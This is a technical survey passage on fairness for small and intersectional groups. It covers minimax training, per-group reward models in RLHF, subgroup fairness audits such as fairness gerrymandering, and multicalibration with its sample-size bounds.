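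### When a model memorises a small group

MinimaxFair uses each group's average error, so it does not treat a group as badly served just because it is small. But averaging gives each member of a small group a lot of influence. If a group of 10 has half the total weight in a sample of 10,000, each member counts about 1,000 times as much as anyone else. A flexible model, such as a large neural network, can reduce the group's training error by memorising those ten answers, without learning anything that helps the group's other members.

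Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, showed how memorising can make minimax training fail. They divided each of three datasets into four or six groups. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the smallest group is waterbirds photographed against a land background. In CelebA, the task is to identify hair colour, and the smallest group is blond men. In MultiNLI, the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. The table shows the worst group's accuracy on new data.

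| Dataset | Smallest group in training | Ordinary training | Minimax training | Minimax training, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 56 of 4,795 | 60.0% | 76.9% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 1,387 of 162,770 | 41.1% | 41.1% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 1,521 of 206,175 | 65.7% | 66.4% | 77.7% |

With standard settings, both ordinary and minimax training reached at least 99 percent accuracy on every group in the training data. Ordinary training had also memorised the small groups, so reweighting did not cause the memorisation, but it had almost no remaining errors to act on. Stopping early prevented the models from fitting the training data perfectly, and reweighting then made a large difference. Stopping minimax training early lowered its average accuracy by between 0.6 and 4.2 percentage points. Without reweighting, early stopping gave a worst-group accuracy of only 6.7 percent on Waterbirds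 and 25.0 percent on CelebA.

A strong penalty on large model parameters had a similar effect on the two image datasets but did not help on MultiNLI. Even with this penalty, the smallest Waterbirds group did 15.4 points worse on new data than in training, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore proposed adding C/√n to each group's training loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant that the designer tunes. This gives small groups more weight in training because their results are expected to deteriorate more on new data.

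If C is 1, this adjustment adds 0.03 to the loss of a group of 1,000 and 0.32 to the loss of a group of 10. Among hundreds of intersectional groups with about 10 people each, the slightly smaller ones could get most of the weight regardless of how well the model served them.

### A separate reward model for each group

More recent evidence comes from language models, where a lack of data from small groups causes problems before the policy is trained. RLHF usually fits one reward model to everyone's judgements, then trains the language model to earn a high reward. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) point out that this averages people's preferences, so each group counts in proportion to its share of the data. They prove that, for a group with distinctive preferences, the shared reward model must differ from the group's own by at least a certain amount, and that this minimum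 rises as the group's share falls.

In one example, a majority preferred positive film reviews and a minority preferred concise ones. After training on a single reward model, the language model wrote very positive reviews but did not make them concise.

MaxMin-RLHF avoids this averaging with its separate reward models. Given a prompt x and two responses y and y′, group u's model r_u assumes that a member of the group prefers y with probability

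$$\sigma\big(r_u(x,y)-r_u(x,y')\big)$$

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the designer does not know who belongs to which group, an algorithm alternates between assigning people to groups and refitting the reward models. The language model then maximises

$$\min_u\ \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The second term is a penalty for moving too far from the original model, π_ref.

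These rewards are not directly comparable between groups. The preference formula depends only on the difference between two rewards, so adding 1 to all of one group's rewards would fit its judgements equally well but could change which group appears worst off. Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, deal with this by requiring every reward function to have the same average under a known baseline policy. Applying this requirement to groups would make the worst-off group the one that gains least compared with the baseline. That may not be the group with the lowest utility if some groups were already worse off under the baseline.

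Separate reward models can represent conflicting preferences better than a single one, though some of the evidence is weak. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) simulated 60 raters who preferred concise, detailed or technical answers. Accuracy in predicting each group's preferences ranged from 40.3 to 56.2 percent with one reward model and from 63.5 to 73.1 percent with three. But each group had 20 raters, so the experiment did not test a group with much less data than the others. It also did not include training a language model on the rewards.

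### How large a minority has to be

A separate reward model learns only from its own group's judgements. *SharedRep-RLHF* repeated the film review experiment with different minority shares and found that the minority's score fell as its share shrank. The minority had to make up about 20 percent of the population before MaxMin-RLHF approached parity between the groups.

The paper explains this with a bound on the error in a group's estimated reward parameters. For a linear reward model, the bound is proportional to

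$$\sqrt{\frac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2N_u}+\lambda B^2}$$

where N_u is the number of judgements from group u and d is the number of reward parameters. The term λB² comes from a stabilising penalty in the estimate and can be very small, and γ is a constant that depends on the range of possible rewards. If 1 percent of 10,000 judgements come from the minority, N_u is 100, and the first term makes the bound ten times as large as it would be with all 10,000. With 1,024 equal cells, each reward model would have only about 10 judgements to learn from.

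The proposed remedy assumes that groups share some traits. It writes a group's reward parameters as

$$\theta_u=\mathbf{B}\,w_u$$

where the columns of **B** represent traits such as a preference for short or correct answers, and w_u says how much weight group u gives to each trait. The algorithm learns **B** from everyone's judgements, so a small group has to provide only enough data to estimate its weights. The idea is similar to shrinkage.

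*SharedRep-RLHF* claims that the error for every group then depends on the total number of judgements, N, instead of N_u. This can't be right for very small groups. The bound would be the same for a group that had provided no judgements, even though nothing in the data would then determine its weights w_u. Sharing data can greatly reduce the number of judgements a small group needs, but the group must still provide some.

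The researchers compared the two methods on two main tasks, each with a majority and a minority whose preferences they simulated with scoring formulas. In the film review task, the majority wanted concise reviews, and the minority gave 70 percent of its weight to positive sentiment and 30 percent to conciseness. On a set of school mathematics problems, both groups gave 20 percent of their weight to correctness. The majority gave the rest to brevity, and the minority gave it to detailed, step-by-step explanation. The table shows the minority's average score.

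| Minority share | Film reviews, separate models | Film reviews, shared traits | Mathematics, separate models | Mathematics, shared traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | Not tested | Not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Training on the true preferences would have given the minority 0.808 in the first task and 0.415 in the second. Sharing traits helped most when the minority was small. In the mathematics task, separate models did better once the minority reached 15 percent, which suggests that a group with enough data of its own can lose by sharing. The scores in that task were also erratic. With separate models, the minority did worse at 5 percent than at 1 percent.

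The shared method suited both tasks because the two groups agreed about conciseness in one and correctness in the other. If groups have no traits in common, the method is the same as MaxMin-RLHF and offers no advantage. Intersectional groups probably share many preferences, because groups such as Black women and Black men have an attribute in common. But a preference found only among Black women would be hard to learn from other people's judgements.

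Another result in the same paper suggests that having many groups would increase the need for data. To be sure of identifying the worst-off group, the algorithm needs a number of judgements that grows roughly as 1/Δ⁴, where Δ measures how clearly that group stands out from the next one. Halving Δ multiplies the requirement by about 16, and with a thousand groups, some are likely to have nearly equal utility. This may overstate the difficulty, since confusing two such groups does little harm.

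### Softer weights and tests with more groups

Training on the lowest reward alone can also waste information, because each update ignores every group but one. Some methods compromise between the average and the minimum. Xiong and Singh combine rewards r_i with weights α_i by the formula

$$\Big(\sum_i\alpha_i\,r_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p},\qquad p\le1$$

This is the weighted average when p is 1, and it approaches the minimum as p goes to minus infinity. They developed it mainly for objectives such as safety and helpfulness, but each reward can also stand for a group. Their algorithm reduces the problem to a series of weighted averages, much like the learner's task in MinimaxFair.

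If the weights are population shares, a softer objective limits the influence of tiny groups. In the earlier example of the cell with 0.1 percent of the population, group maximin required everyone else to lose 0.2 so that the cell could gain 0.01. The softer objective rejects that trade at p = −11 and accepts it at p = −12, so it can strongly favour the worse-off without always choosing the policy that is best for the cell.

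*APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) tested another compromise on eight countries in an international opinion survey and eight demographic groups in an American one. The method keeps a running average h_g of each group's past reward and weights the group in proportion to exp((1 − h_g)/0.1). Every group keeps some influence, but those with low rewards get more. Across three small language models, this improved the worst group's score by up to 28 percent compared with training on the average reward. On the international survey, it also produced a higher worst-group score than training on the minimum alone. The scores measured how well the language model's answers matched another model's predictions of each group's opinions, so errors in those predictions could affect the results.

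Eight groups is more than the two or three in most experiments with language models. Sagawa and colleagues, who worked with image and text classifiers, used 64 in a supplementary experiment. Ten binary attributes produce 1,024 intersectional groups, and none of these studies trained a policy on anything close to that many.

Methods that work for a few groups may also need different settings for many. Suppose that in Srewa and colleagues' method, one group has a running average of 0.5 and all the others have 0.7. With eight groups, the worst-off group gets 51 percent of the weight. With 1,024 groups, it gets 0.7 percent, and the policy would hardly respond to its low reward. Replacing 0.1 with 0.02 in the formula would raise its weight to 96 percent, but would also make the weights much more sensitive to errors in the reward estimates. These errors are largest for the smallest groups.

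## Fairness gerrymandering and auditing large classes of subgroups

A search over many groups is also useful when a regulator or customer wants to check a trained model. Much of the work on this kind of audit is about whether a model treats groups alike. That standard differs from group maximin, but the search is nearly the same.

### Gerrymandering and subgroup fairness

Kearns and colleagues use the term fairness gerrymandering for a model that looks fair on each listed group but treats some combination of attributes badly. Their example classifier accepts all Black men and white women and nobody else, so its acceptance rate is 50 percent for each race and each gender. If half the population deserves acceptance, independently of race and gender, the classifier also wrongly accepts 50 percent of the undeserving people of each race and each gender, but all of the undeserving Black men and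 none of the undeserving Black women. This can happen unintentionally, because a training algorithm that must equalise rates across a few broad groups can do so by shifting its errors between combinations of attributes.

Kearns and colleagues' remedy is to set a limit for every group in a large class. A model satisfies their definition of subgroup fairness if

$$\alpha(g)\,\beta(g)\le\gamma\qquad\text{for every } g\in\mathcal{G}$$

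where α(g) is the group mass, β(g) is the absolute difference between the group's acceptance rate and the overall rate, and γ is a threshold. A second version compares false positive rates, meaning the share of true negatives that the model wrongly labels positive. In that version α(g) counts only group members who are true negatives.

In the toy example, Black women have a mass of 0.25 and a disparity of 0.5, so their unfairness is the product, 0.125, while every marginal group has an unfairness of 0. In a population of 1,000, the 250 Black women would get 125 acceptances at the overall rate, but they get none. Dividing those 125 missing acceptances by the population gives the unfairness of 0.125.

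### Why not every subset can count as a group

Group maximin is still a usable objective when every large enough subset counts as a group, but almost no model that makes mistakes can treat every subset equally. Suppose half the population are true negatives and the model wrongly accepts a tenth of them. The people it wrongly accepted form a subset that is 5 percent of the population and has a false positive rate of 100 percent, compared with 10 percent overall. Their unfairness is the subset's share of the population times the gap between the two rates, or 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045. A model that makes definite decisions can avoid this unfairness only by wrongly accepting either none of the true negatives or all of them. Kearns and colleagues compare a complaint on behalf of such a subset to overfitting, because the subset is defined by the mistakes after they have happened.

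They therefore require the group class to have a bounded VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of people that the groups can divide in every possible way. If the groups are "everyone older than t" for each age t, the VC dimension is 1, because a group can include or exclude any one person, but no group includes the younger of two people and leaves out the older. For conjunctions of d binary attributes, the VC dimension is d when d is at least 2. If every subset counts as a group, the VC dimension is unbounded.

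If the class of groups has bounded VC dimension, an auditor can estimate the unfairness of every group at once from a sample of moderate size. Suppose the auditor knows the overall acceptance rate and wants to estimate every conjunction's unfairness to within 0.01, with 95 percent confidence. By a standard bound, a sample of about 73,000 people is enough for ten binary attributes and 183,000 for thirty, although thirty attributes define 206 trillion conjunctions. This is consistent with the earlier results about small groups, because the precision of 0.01 applies to the product of a group's mass and its disparity. For a group with 0.1 percent of the population, that precision gives no information about the disparity.

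### Auditing as a learning problem

Even with a large enough sample, there can be too many conjunctions to check one by one. Kearns and colleagues proved that searching for an unfair group is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, in which a learner receives examples with yes-or-no labels. If some rule in a given class predicts the labels noticeably better than a coin toss, the learner must find a rule that also beats a coin toss, though possibly by less.

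The link between the two is that an unfair group is a clue to the model's decisions. Suppose a model accepts half of all people, and group g has an acceptance rate of ½ + β. Someone who knows only who belongs to g can predict "accepted" for members and "rejected" for everyone else. The accuracy of this prediction is

$$\alpha\Big(\tfrac12+\beta\Big)+\Big[\tfrac12-\alpha\Big(\tfrac12-\beta\Big)\Big]=\tfrac12+2\alpha\beta$$

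The first term covers accepted members and the second covers rejected non-members. The advantage over a coin toss is therefore exactly twice the group's unfairness. If the group's acceptance rate is below average, the same holds for the opposite prediction. In the toy example, predicting "rejected" for Black women and "accepted" for everyone else is right 75 percent of the time, which equals 0.5 + 2 × 0.125.

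The proof uses this link in both directions:

- **From learning to auditing.** The auditor labels each person with the model's decision and asks a learning algorithm to predict that decision from protected attributes alone. If the algorithm beats a coin toss, the people for whom it predicts acceptance form an unfair group.
- **From auditing to learning.** Someone with a learning problem pretends that the labels are a model's decisions and runs an auditor on them. Any unfair group that the auditor finds predicts the labels better than a coin toss.

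For false positive rates, the auditor does the same using only people whose true label is negative. If the model does not accept exactly half of people, the auditor can give the accepted and the rejected equal total weight.

The equivalence means auditing is as hard as agnostic learning. Under standard complexity assumptions, no algorithm can audit all conjunctions in polynomial time on every possible population. The same is true of halfspaces, which are groups defined by whether a weighted sum of attributes exceeds a cutoff.

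*Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (2024) proves that auditing halfspaces remains hard even when the attributes follow a normal distribution, so the difficulty is not limited to contrived populations. Huang and Juba (2026), in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals*, extended this to halfspaces whose boundary passes through the centre of the distribution. Every such group contains exactly half the population, so the difficulty comes entirely from searching for the group, not from small samples. Their proof assumes that learning with errors, a problem from cryptography, is hard. Under that assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee finding a group whose unfairness is even 1 percent of the maximum as the number of attributes grows.

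These results rule out a guarantee for every model, but not methods that usually work. Logistic regression, boosting and neural networks often succeed at learning problems that are hard in the worst case. Because the equivalence holds separately for each population, an algorithm that predicts a model's decisions well on a dataset also audits well on that dataset. If the algorithm finds an unfair group, anyone can check the result by calculating that group's acceptance rate, but if it finds none, it may have missed one.

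### The game between a learner and an auditor

Kearns and colleagues train a model to satisfy the definition by setting up a game much like the one others later used for group maximin. The learner tries to minimise overall error plus a penalty for unfairness. In each round, the auditor looks for the group with the greatest unfairness and, if that unfairness exceeds γ, adds a penalty of weight C for that group.

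The learner solves an ordinary classification problem in which different mistakes add different amounts to the loss. Suppose a group contains 20 percent of the true negatives and has too high a false positive rate, and the penalty on it has a weight of 10. An ordinary mistake adds 1 to the loss. A false positive inside the group adds 1 + 10 × 0.8 = 9, and one outside it adds 1 − 10 × 0.2 = −1. The learner can therefore lower its loss by making false positives outside the group, since raising the overall rate also narrows the gap. An algorithm for group maximin never rewards an error in this way.

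Kearns and colleagues give two versions of the algorithm. One comes within a tolerance ν of the optimum, with probability at least 1 − δ, after

$$T=\frac{4\sqrt{n}\,\ln(2/\delta)}{\nu^4}$$

rounds, provided both players have perfect oracles. With 1,994 data points and ν and δ both at 0.05, that is about 105 million rounds. They therefore ran the other version, which uses fictitious play. In place of oracles, they used linear regression to predict the cost of each possible label.

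The experiment used the Communities and Crime dataset, which describes 1,994 American communities by 122 features. The task was to predict which communities were in the top 30 percent for violent crime. Eighteen features counted as protected, mostly the racial make-up of the community and its police force and the average income of each racial group. The groups were halfspaces over these 18 features, so they consisted of communities rather than individual people.

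Most runs had roughly settled by 8,000 rounds. The resulting models ranged from an error of about 21 percent with no unfairness that the auditor could find to an error of about 12 percent with an unfairness of 0.025. Even the fairest model did better than predicting low crime everywhere, which would give an error of 30 percent. An unfairness of 0.025 is substantial for a large group. If a group's low-crime communities make up 10 percent of the dataset, its false positive rate could differ from the overall rate by 25 percentage points.

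In a follow-up, *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) tested the method on four datasets.

| Dataset | Records | Protected attributes | Error of always guessing the commoner answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | 18 | 30% |
| Law School | 2,053 | 4 | 49% |
| Student | 396 | 5 | 47% |
| Adult | 2,021 | 3 | 50% |

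The algorithm usually converged quickly, and the researchers found that large gains in fairness were possible with a mild loss of accuracy. They also ran the auditor on models they had trained to equalise false positive rates only across marginal groups. These models often had substantial subgroup unfairness, so gerrymandering can happen on real data without anyone intending it.

Both studies measured error and unfairness on the same data they used for training. They aimed to test whether the algorithm worked, and the bound on sampling error applies when the dataset is large enough. A dataset of 396 students may be too small. If half of them are true negatives, sampling error alone can give a single large group an unfairness of nearly 0.01, and searching for the worst group would produce a higher value. Some of the unfairness in the smaller datasets may have been noise.

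### Exact search for the worst subgroup

Because a heuristic auditor can miss the worst group, other researchers have looked for methods that are certain to find it. Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy*, start from a comparison of two populations, μ and ν. Their measure is the largest difference in any conjunction's share of the two:

$$\mathrm{MSD}(\mu,\nu)=\max_{S}\,\big|\mu(S)-\nu(S)\big|$$

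The two populations can be a training set and a census, to test whether the training data are representative. They can also be the people a model accepts and the people it rejects. In the toy example, Black women are 0 percent of those accepted and 50 percent of those rejected, so the discrepancy is 0.5.

Most other measures of the distance between two populations need samples that grow exponentially with the number of attributes. Total variation, for instance, adds up the differences over all cells, so it also adds up the sampling error in all of them. The maximum subgroup discrepancy needs a sample that grows only in proportion to the number of attributes. If N is the size of the smaller sample and there are d binary attributes, the true discrepancy exceeds the measured one by no more than

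$$4\sqrt{\frac{2d+\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

with probability at least 1 − 2δ. For a margin of 0.05 and 95 percent confidence, this works out at about 14,000 people from each population plus 6,400 for every attribute, or 78,000 for ten attributes. The economy has a price, however. The measure compares shares of whole populations, so a group with 0.5 percent of each sample adds almost nothing to it, however badly the model treats a few of its members.

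Němeček and colleagues use mixed-integer optimisation, a method for problems in which some variables must be whole numbers, to find the worst conjunction. Each attribute value has a variable that is 1 if the conjunction requires that value and 0 if it does not. Constraints ensure that a person counts as a member only if they meet every requirement, and that the group has at least ten members in the sample. The solver can rule out large batches of conjunctions without examining each one, and can prove that none is worse than the one it found.

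They tested this on ten datasets from the American census, with 3 to 14 protected attributes and between about 1,200 and more than five billion subgroups. Within a ten-minute limit, the solver nearly always found the worst group and proved it was the worst. It ran out of time in 13 runs, all on datasets with many attributes and many records. Estimates of the discrepancy also stabilised with far smaller samples than estimates of total variation did. The maximum mean discrepancy, a rival measure, performed about as well in these tests, but it does not identify a subgroup that an organisation could investigate.

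The search also works for subgroup fairness. In *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2026), the researchers proved that when μ is the accepted and ν the rejected, each group's discrepancy is

$$\big|\mu(S)-\nu(S)\big|=\frac{\alpha(S)\,\beta(S)}{p\,(1-p)}$$

where p is the overall acceptance rate. The denominator is the same for every group, so both measures single out the same worst group. In the toy example, 0.125 / 0.25 gives the discrepancy of 0.5.

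They then compared their search with GerryFair, the software that implements Kearns and colleagues' method, on samples of 50,000 people from five census datasets. They searched for unfairness in the true labels, which is equivalent to auditing a perfect classifier. When searching for the worst halfspace, the exact solver consistently found groups with notably greater unfairness than GerryFair did, even when limited to five minutes. GerryFair could therefore miss a worse group and classify a model as fair. The solver did not have time to prove that its own halfspaces were the worst, so worse ones might exist. It did prove this for conjunctions, such as "disabled women over sixty", which are easier to act on than weighted sums of attributes.

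The same solver can train models. It first finds the best model without fairness constraints, then searches for a group that violates the limit, adds a constraint for that group, and repeats. The researchers trained linear classifiers on 10,000 people from each dataset and tested them on another 10,000, with a limit of 0.01 in four datasets and 0.005 in the fifth. One dataset had 56 million possible conjunctions, but no model needed more than 47 constraints, and most needed far fewer. Accuracy fell modestly. The models met the limit on the training data and mostly stayed below 1.5 times the limit on new data.

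Such a small number of constraints is enough partly because the definition exempts nearly all of the groups. With a threshold of 0.01 and 10,000 people, a group with fewer than 100 true negatives satisfies the limit automatically. Most of the groups defined by the 56 million conjunctions must have fewer than that.

### The dispute over weighting by group mass

Himmelreich and colleagues regard this exemption as a moral defect. Under the definition, a group a tenth the size of another may have a disparity ten times as large. The table shows the largest gap that a threshold of 0.01 allows.

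| Group's share of the population | Largest permitted gap |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 percentage points |
| 10% | 10 percentage points |
| 2% | 50 percentage points |
| Under 1% | No limit |

If a group makes up less than 1 percent of the population, a model could be wrong about all its members, right about everyone else, and still pass the audit. The exemption can be wider for acceptance rates. If the overall rate is 50 percent, no group's rate can differ from it by more than 50 points, so groups with less than 2 percent of the population have no protection. Himmelreich and colleagues argue that fairness standards should not be lower for some groups than for others, especially since small groups are likely to include those that have faced discrimination. They add that a group can be a small share of the data but large in absolute numbers. In a country of 60 million, for example, 1 percent is 600,000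 people.

They also object to the incentives, because an organisation could pass more easily by collecting less data on a group its model serves badly. Suppose a model has an accuracy of 15 percent on one group and 85 percent overall. If the group makes up 1 percent of the data, the model's unfairness is 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007, and it passes at a threshold of 0.01. If the organisation collects more data on the group until it makes up 20 percent, the unfairness is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, and the same model fails. Overall accuracy would also fall as the group's share grew, which would reduce the unfairness to about 0.11, but the model would still fail.

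Himmelreich and colleagues looked for this effect by varying how much of a small group's data they included. In two of the four datasets they present in detail, measured unfairness rose for every small group as they added its data. In the other two, it rose for nearly all small groups, at least at first. When they instead added data from the whole population in proportion, unfairness stayed about the same or fell.

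This second result suggests an answer to the incentive objection. Kearns and colleagues define a group's mass as its share of the population, not of the dataset. If the group makes up 1 percent of the population, an auditor who collects extra data on it can weight the records back to 1 percent, and the verdict need not change. If it makes up 20 percent, the first dataset was unrepresentative and the new data corrected a mistaken pass. The objection still matters when the auditor does not know the true shares, or when the audited organisation supplies the data.

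Weighting the records does not resolve the complaint that small groups go unprotected. Kearns and colleagues defend the allowance for small groups as statistically necessary, because an auditor could not otherwise estimate their disparities. The more recent *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* supports this premise, finding that when groups are defined finely enough, the uncertainty in each disparity exceeds the disparity itself.

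But the precision of an estimate depends on how many members of a group are in the sample, not on their share of it. In a sample of 100,000, a group that makes up 0.5 percent of the population has 500 members. The standard error of its acceptance rate is at most 2.2 percentage points, so an auditor could detect a gap of 30 points with near certainty. Yet its unfairness under the definition is only 0.005 × 0.3 = 0.0015, below a threshold of 0.01. The statistical argument is a reason for caution about groups with ten members in the data, but not for ignoring this one. As the sample grows, an auditor could assess more of the groups that the definition exempts.

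An auditor can allow for noise without using group mass. Himmelreich and colleagues' optimist's and pessimist's tests use each group's absolute size instead. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* proposes counting only the part of a disparity that exceeds what sampling error could explain, but tests this on at most a few hundred subgroups. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) applies a similar approach to language models. It asks each model about 10,000 invented people with six identity attributes and controls the overall chance of a false alarm across 738 subgroups.

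That audit tests for interaction effects, so it can miss the worst-off subgroup. Suppose being disabled lowers a person's utility by 0.2 and being old lowers it by another 0.2. Old disabled people are then 0.4 worse off than young people without disabilities, but the audit would not flag them because the two effects add up without interacting.

Weighting a group's disparity by its mass is useful because the product measures how many decisions would have to change. A regulator with limited time might reasonably start with the group where that number is highest. But this supports ranking cases by the number of people affected, whereas group maximin gives a small group's average the same standing as a large one's.

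### Searching for the group with the lowest utility

The auditor's search can work for group maximin with a small change. In Kearns and colleagues' search for groups with too low a rate, each person's score is the overall rate minus that person's own outcome, and the auditor looks for the group with the highest total score. To look for low utility instead, the auditor can give each person a score of c − u, where u is the person's utility and c is a chosen level, as in the adjustment to Eaton and colleagues' rewards.

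One search finds the group with the largest total shortfall, which favours large groups. Repeating the search removes this bias:

1. Set c to the population's average utility.
2. Find the group with the highest total score.
3. If the total is positive, lower c to that group's average and search again.
4. If no group has a positive total, stop. The last group found has the lowest average.

Suppose the population averages 0.60, a group of 10,000 people averages 0.55 and a group of 500 averages 0.30. The first search finds the large group because its total shortfall is 500, compared with 150 for the small group. With c at 0.55, the large group's total shortfall is zero and the small group's is 125, so the second search finds the small group. With c at 0.30, no group has a lower average, and the search ends.

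The result is certain only if each search is exact. The search also returns the measured minimum, which is a biased estimate of the true minimum, so the auditor needs a minimum group size well above the ten people used in Němeček and colleagues' solver.

An audit for equal treatment cannot replace this search. Kearns and colleagues point out that a model that gives everyone the same label satisfies all their constraints. If acceptance is worth 1 and rejection 0, rejecting everyone gives a minimum utility of 0 and accepting everyone gives a minimum of 1, but both models have an unfairness of 0. A model can also fail the audit because it helps only some people. Suppose everyone has a utility of 0.5, and a new policy raises half the population to 0.9. The average becomes 0.7, each half differs from it by 0.2, and the unfairness rises from 0 to 0.1, although nobody is worse off.

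The audit becomes informative about the worst-off group only when it compares average utilities and the auditor also knows the population's average, W. A pass then guarantees that

$$W_g\ \ge\ W-\frac{\gamma}{\alpha(g)}$$

If W is 0.80 and γ is 0.01, a group with 10 percent of the population must have an average utility of at least 0.70. For a group with 1 percent, the minimum is −0.20, which is lower than any utility the group could have.

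## Calibrated predictions for every subgroup

A designer can check whether a model's predictions are right about each group, instead of comparing how it treats different groups. For example, a lender might want 60 percent of applicants with a predicted 60 percent chance of repaying to repay, both among Black women and among applicants in general. Accurate predictions for many groups make the worst-off group's utility easier to calculate, but they do not protect that group by themselves.

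### From calibration to multicalibration

Let f(X) be the predicted probability for a person with features X, and let Y be the outcome, either 1 or 0. A predictor is calibrated if the outcome occurs at rate v among the people who receive the prediction v:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid f(X)=v]=v\qquad\text{for every } v$$

A predictor can be calibrated for each race and each gender but still be wrong about intersectional groups. Suppose Black men and white women repay 80 percent of their loans, Black women and white men repay 40 percent, and the four groups are the same size. A predictor that gives everyone a 0.6 chance of repayment is calibrated for the whole population, for each race and for each gender. Yet its prediction is 0.2 too low for Black men and white women, and 0.2 too high for Black women and white men.

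Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Multicalibration*, therefore require accuracy on every group in a large class, such as all conjunctions of a few attributes. The weaker of their two standards, now known as multiaccuracy, concerns only each group's average prediction:

$$\big|\mathbb{E}[f(X)-Y\mid g]\big|\le\alpha\qquad\text{for every } g\in\mathcal{G}$$

Multicalibration applies the same test separately at each predicted level:

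$$\big|\mathbb{E}[f(X)-Y\mid g,\ f(X)=v]\big|\le\alpha\qquad\text{for every } g\in\mathcal{G}\text{ and every } v$$

The full definition lets the predictor fail this test for a share α of each group's members. *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them ALL* (Halevy, Hou and Badrinath, 2025) illustrates the test with a tumour classifier. If α is 0.05 and the classifier gives some Latine patients a 60 percent chance of malignancy, between 55 and 65 percent of those patients must have a malignant tumour.

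A predictor can be multiaccurate without being multicalibrated. Suppose half of a group's members receive a prediction of 0.2 and half receive 0.8, but the true rates in those halves are 0.4 and 0.6. Predictions and outcomes both average 0.5, so the predictor is accurate on average for the group, but it is off by 0.2 at each prediction level.

### The patching algorithm

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' algorithm divides the range of predictions into levels of width λ. A slice consists of the members of one group whose predictions fall in one level. The algorithm repeatedly finds a slice where the predictions are off and corrects them.

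1. Give everyone a prediction of 0.5. Later versions often start from an existing model's predictions.
2. Look for a slice whose average prediction differs from its average outcome by more than a set tolerance. Ignore any slice that contains less than a share αλ of its group.
3. Shift every prediction in that slice by the difference.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no slice needs correcting.

Because groups overlap, correcting the predictions for Black women also changes the predictions for women as a whole and may leave those miscalibrated. The algorithm still stops, because every correction lowers the mean squared error of the predictions.

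For example, suppose a slice contains 10 percent of the population, and everyone in it has a prediction of 0.6 but the true rate is 0.4. The mean squared error in the slice is 0.4 × 0.4² + 0.6 × 0.6² = 0.28. Shifting the predictions to 0.4 lowers it to 0.4 × 0.6² + 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.24. The reduction is 0.04 within the slice, or 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.004 across the population. In general, the reduction across the population equals the slice's share of the population times the square of the shift.

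When everyone has a prediction of 0.5, the mean squared error is 0.25. It cannot fall below 0, so there is room for at most 62 corrections as large as this one. Smaller corrections make less progress. If every group has a mass of at least γ, the smallest slice that the algorithm corrects has a mass of αλγ, and the shift is on the order of α. Each correction then lowers the error by at least an amount on the order of α³λγ. With λ equal to α, the number of corrections is at most on the order of

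$$\frac{1}{\alpha^4\gamma}$$

This bound depends on the size of the smallest group but not on the number of groups, so the list of corrections that makes up the final predictor can stay fairly short even when the class is huge. With α at 0.1 and the smallest group at 1 percent of the population, the bound is a million corrections, ignoring constants. If the smallest group were 0.1 percent, it would be ten million.

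The search before each correction takes longer when there are more groups. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) gives a bound on the order of |𝒢|/(α³λ²γ) iterations, the product of the number of corrections and the |𝒢|/λ slices that the algorithm may have to check before each one. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that a learning algorithm can replace these one-by-one checks, and that the problem is then as hard as weak agnostic learning, as auditing is.

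*Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the algorithm that always corrects the slice with the highest product of mass and squared error. It stops after fewer than 4/α² rounds, however small the groups are. But its guarantee is weaker for small groups, because a slice with very few people has a low product even if its predictions are badly wrong.

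### How many people the data must include

The slices depend on earlier corrections, so an algorithm that keeps consulting the same sample can end up fitting its noise. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit this with a technique from differential privacy, a field that studies how to answer questions about data without revealing much about individual records. The algorithm submits its current average prediction for a slice and receives an estimate of the true average only if its guess is clearly wrong. The sample size that they prove sufficient is on the order of

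$$\frac{\log|\mathcal{G}|}{\alpha^{11/2}\,\gamma^{3/2}}$$

Squaring the number of groups doubles the required sample size, but making the smallest group ten times smaller multiplies it by about 32. For the 59,048 proper conjunctions of ten binary attributes, with α at 0.1 and γ at 0.01, the formula gives about 3.5 billion people, ignoring constant factors. Because the formula is a guarantee for the hardest cases, it is far too pessimistic for planning a study.

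*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) establishes how far such guarantees can improve. It adds up the errors at all predicted levels and requires

$$\max_{g\in\mathcal{G}}\ \sum_v\Big|\mathbb{E}\big[g(X)\,\mathbf{1}\{f(X)=v\}\,(v-Y)\big]\Big|\le\varepsilon$$

where g(X) is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else. By this measure, the guarantee for the original algorithm requires a sample on the order of ε⁻⁷. Later algorithms reduced this to ε⁻⁴ and then ε⁻³, and the paper proves that no method can do better than ε⁻³, apart from logarithmic factors, if the number of groups may grow as ε shrinks. Calibration without groups needs only ε⁻², since a predictor can give everyone the overall average. At ε = 0.05, these figures are 8,000 and 400 people before constants.

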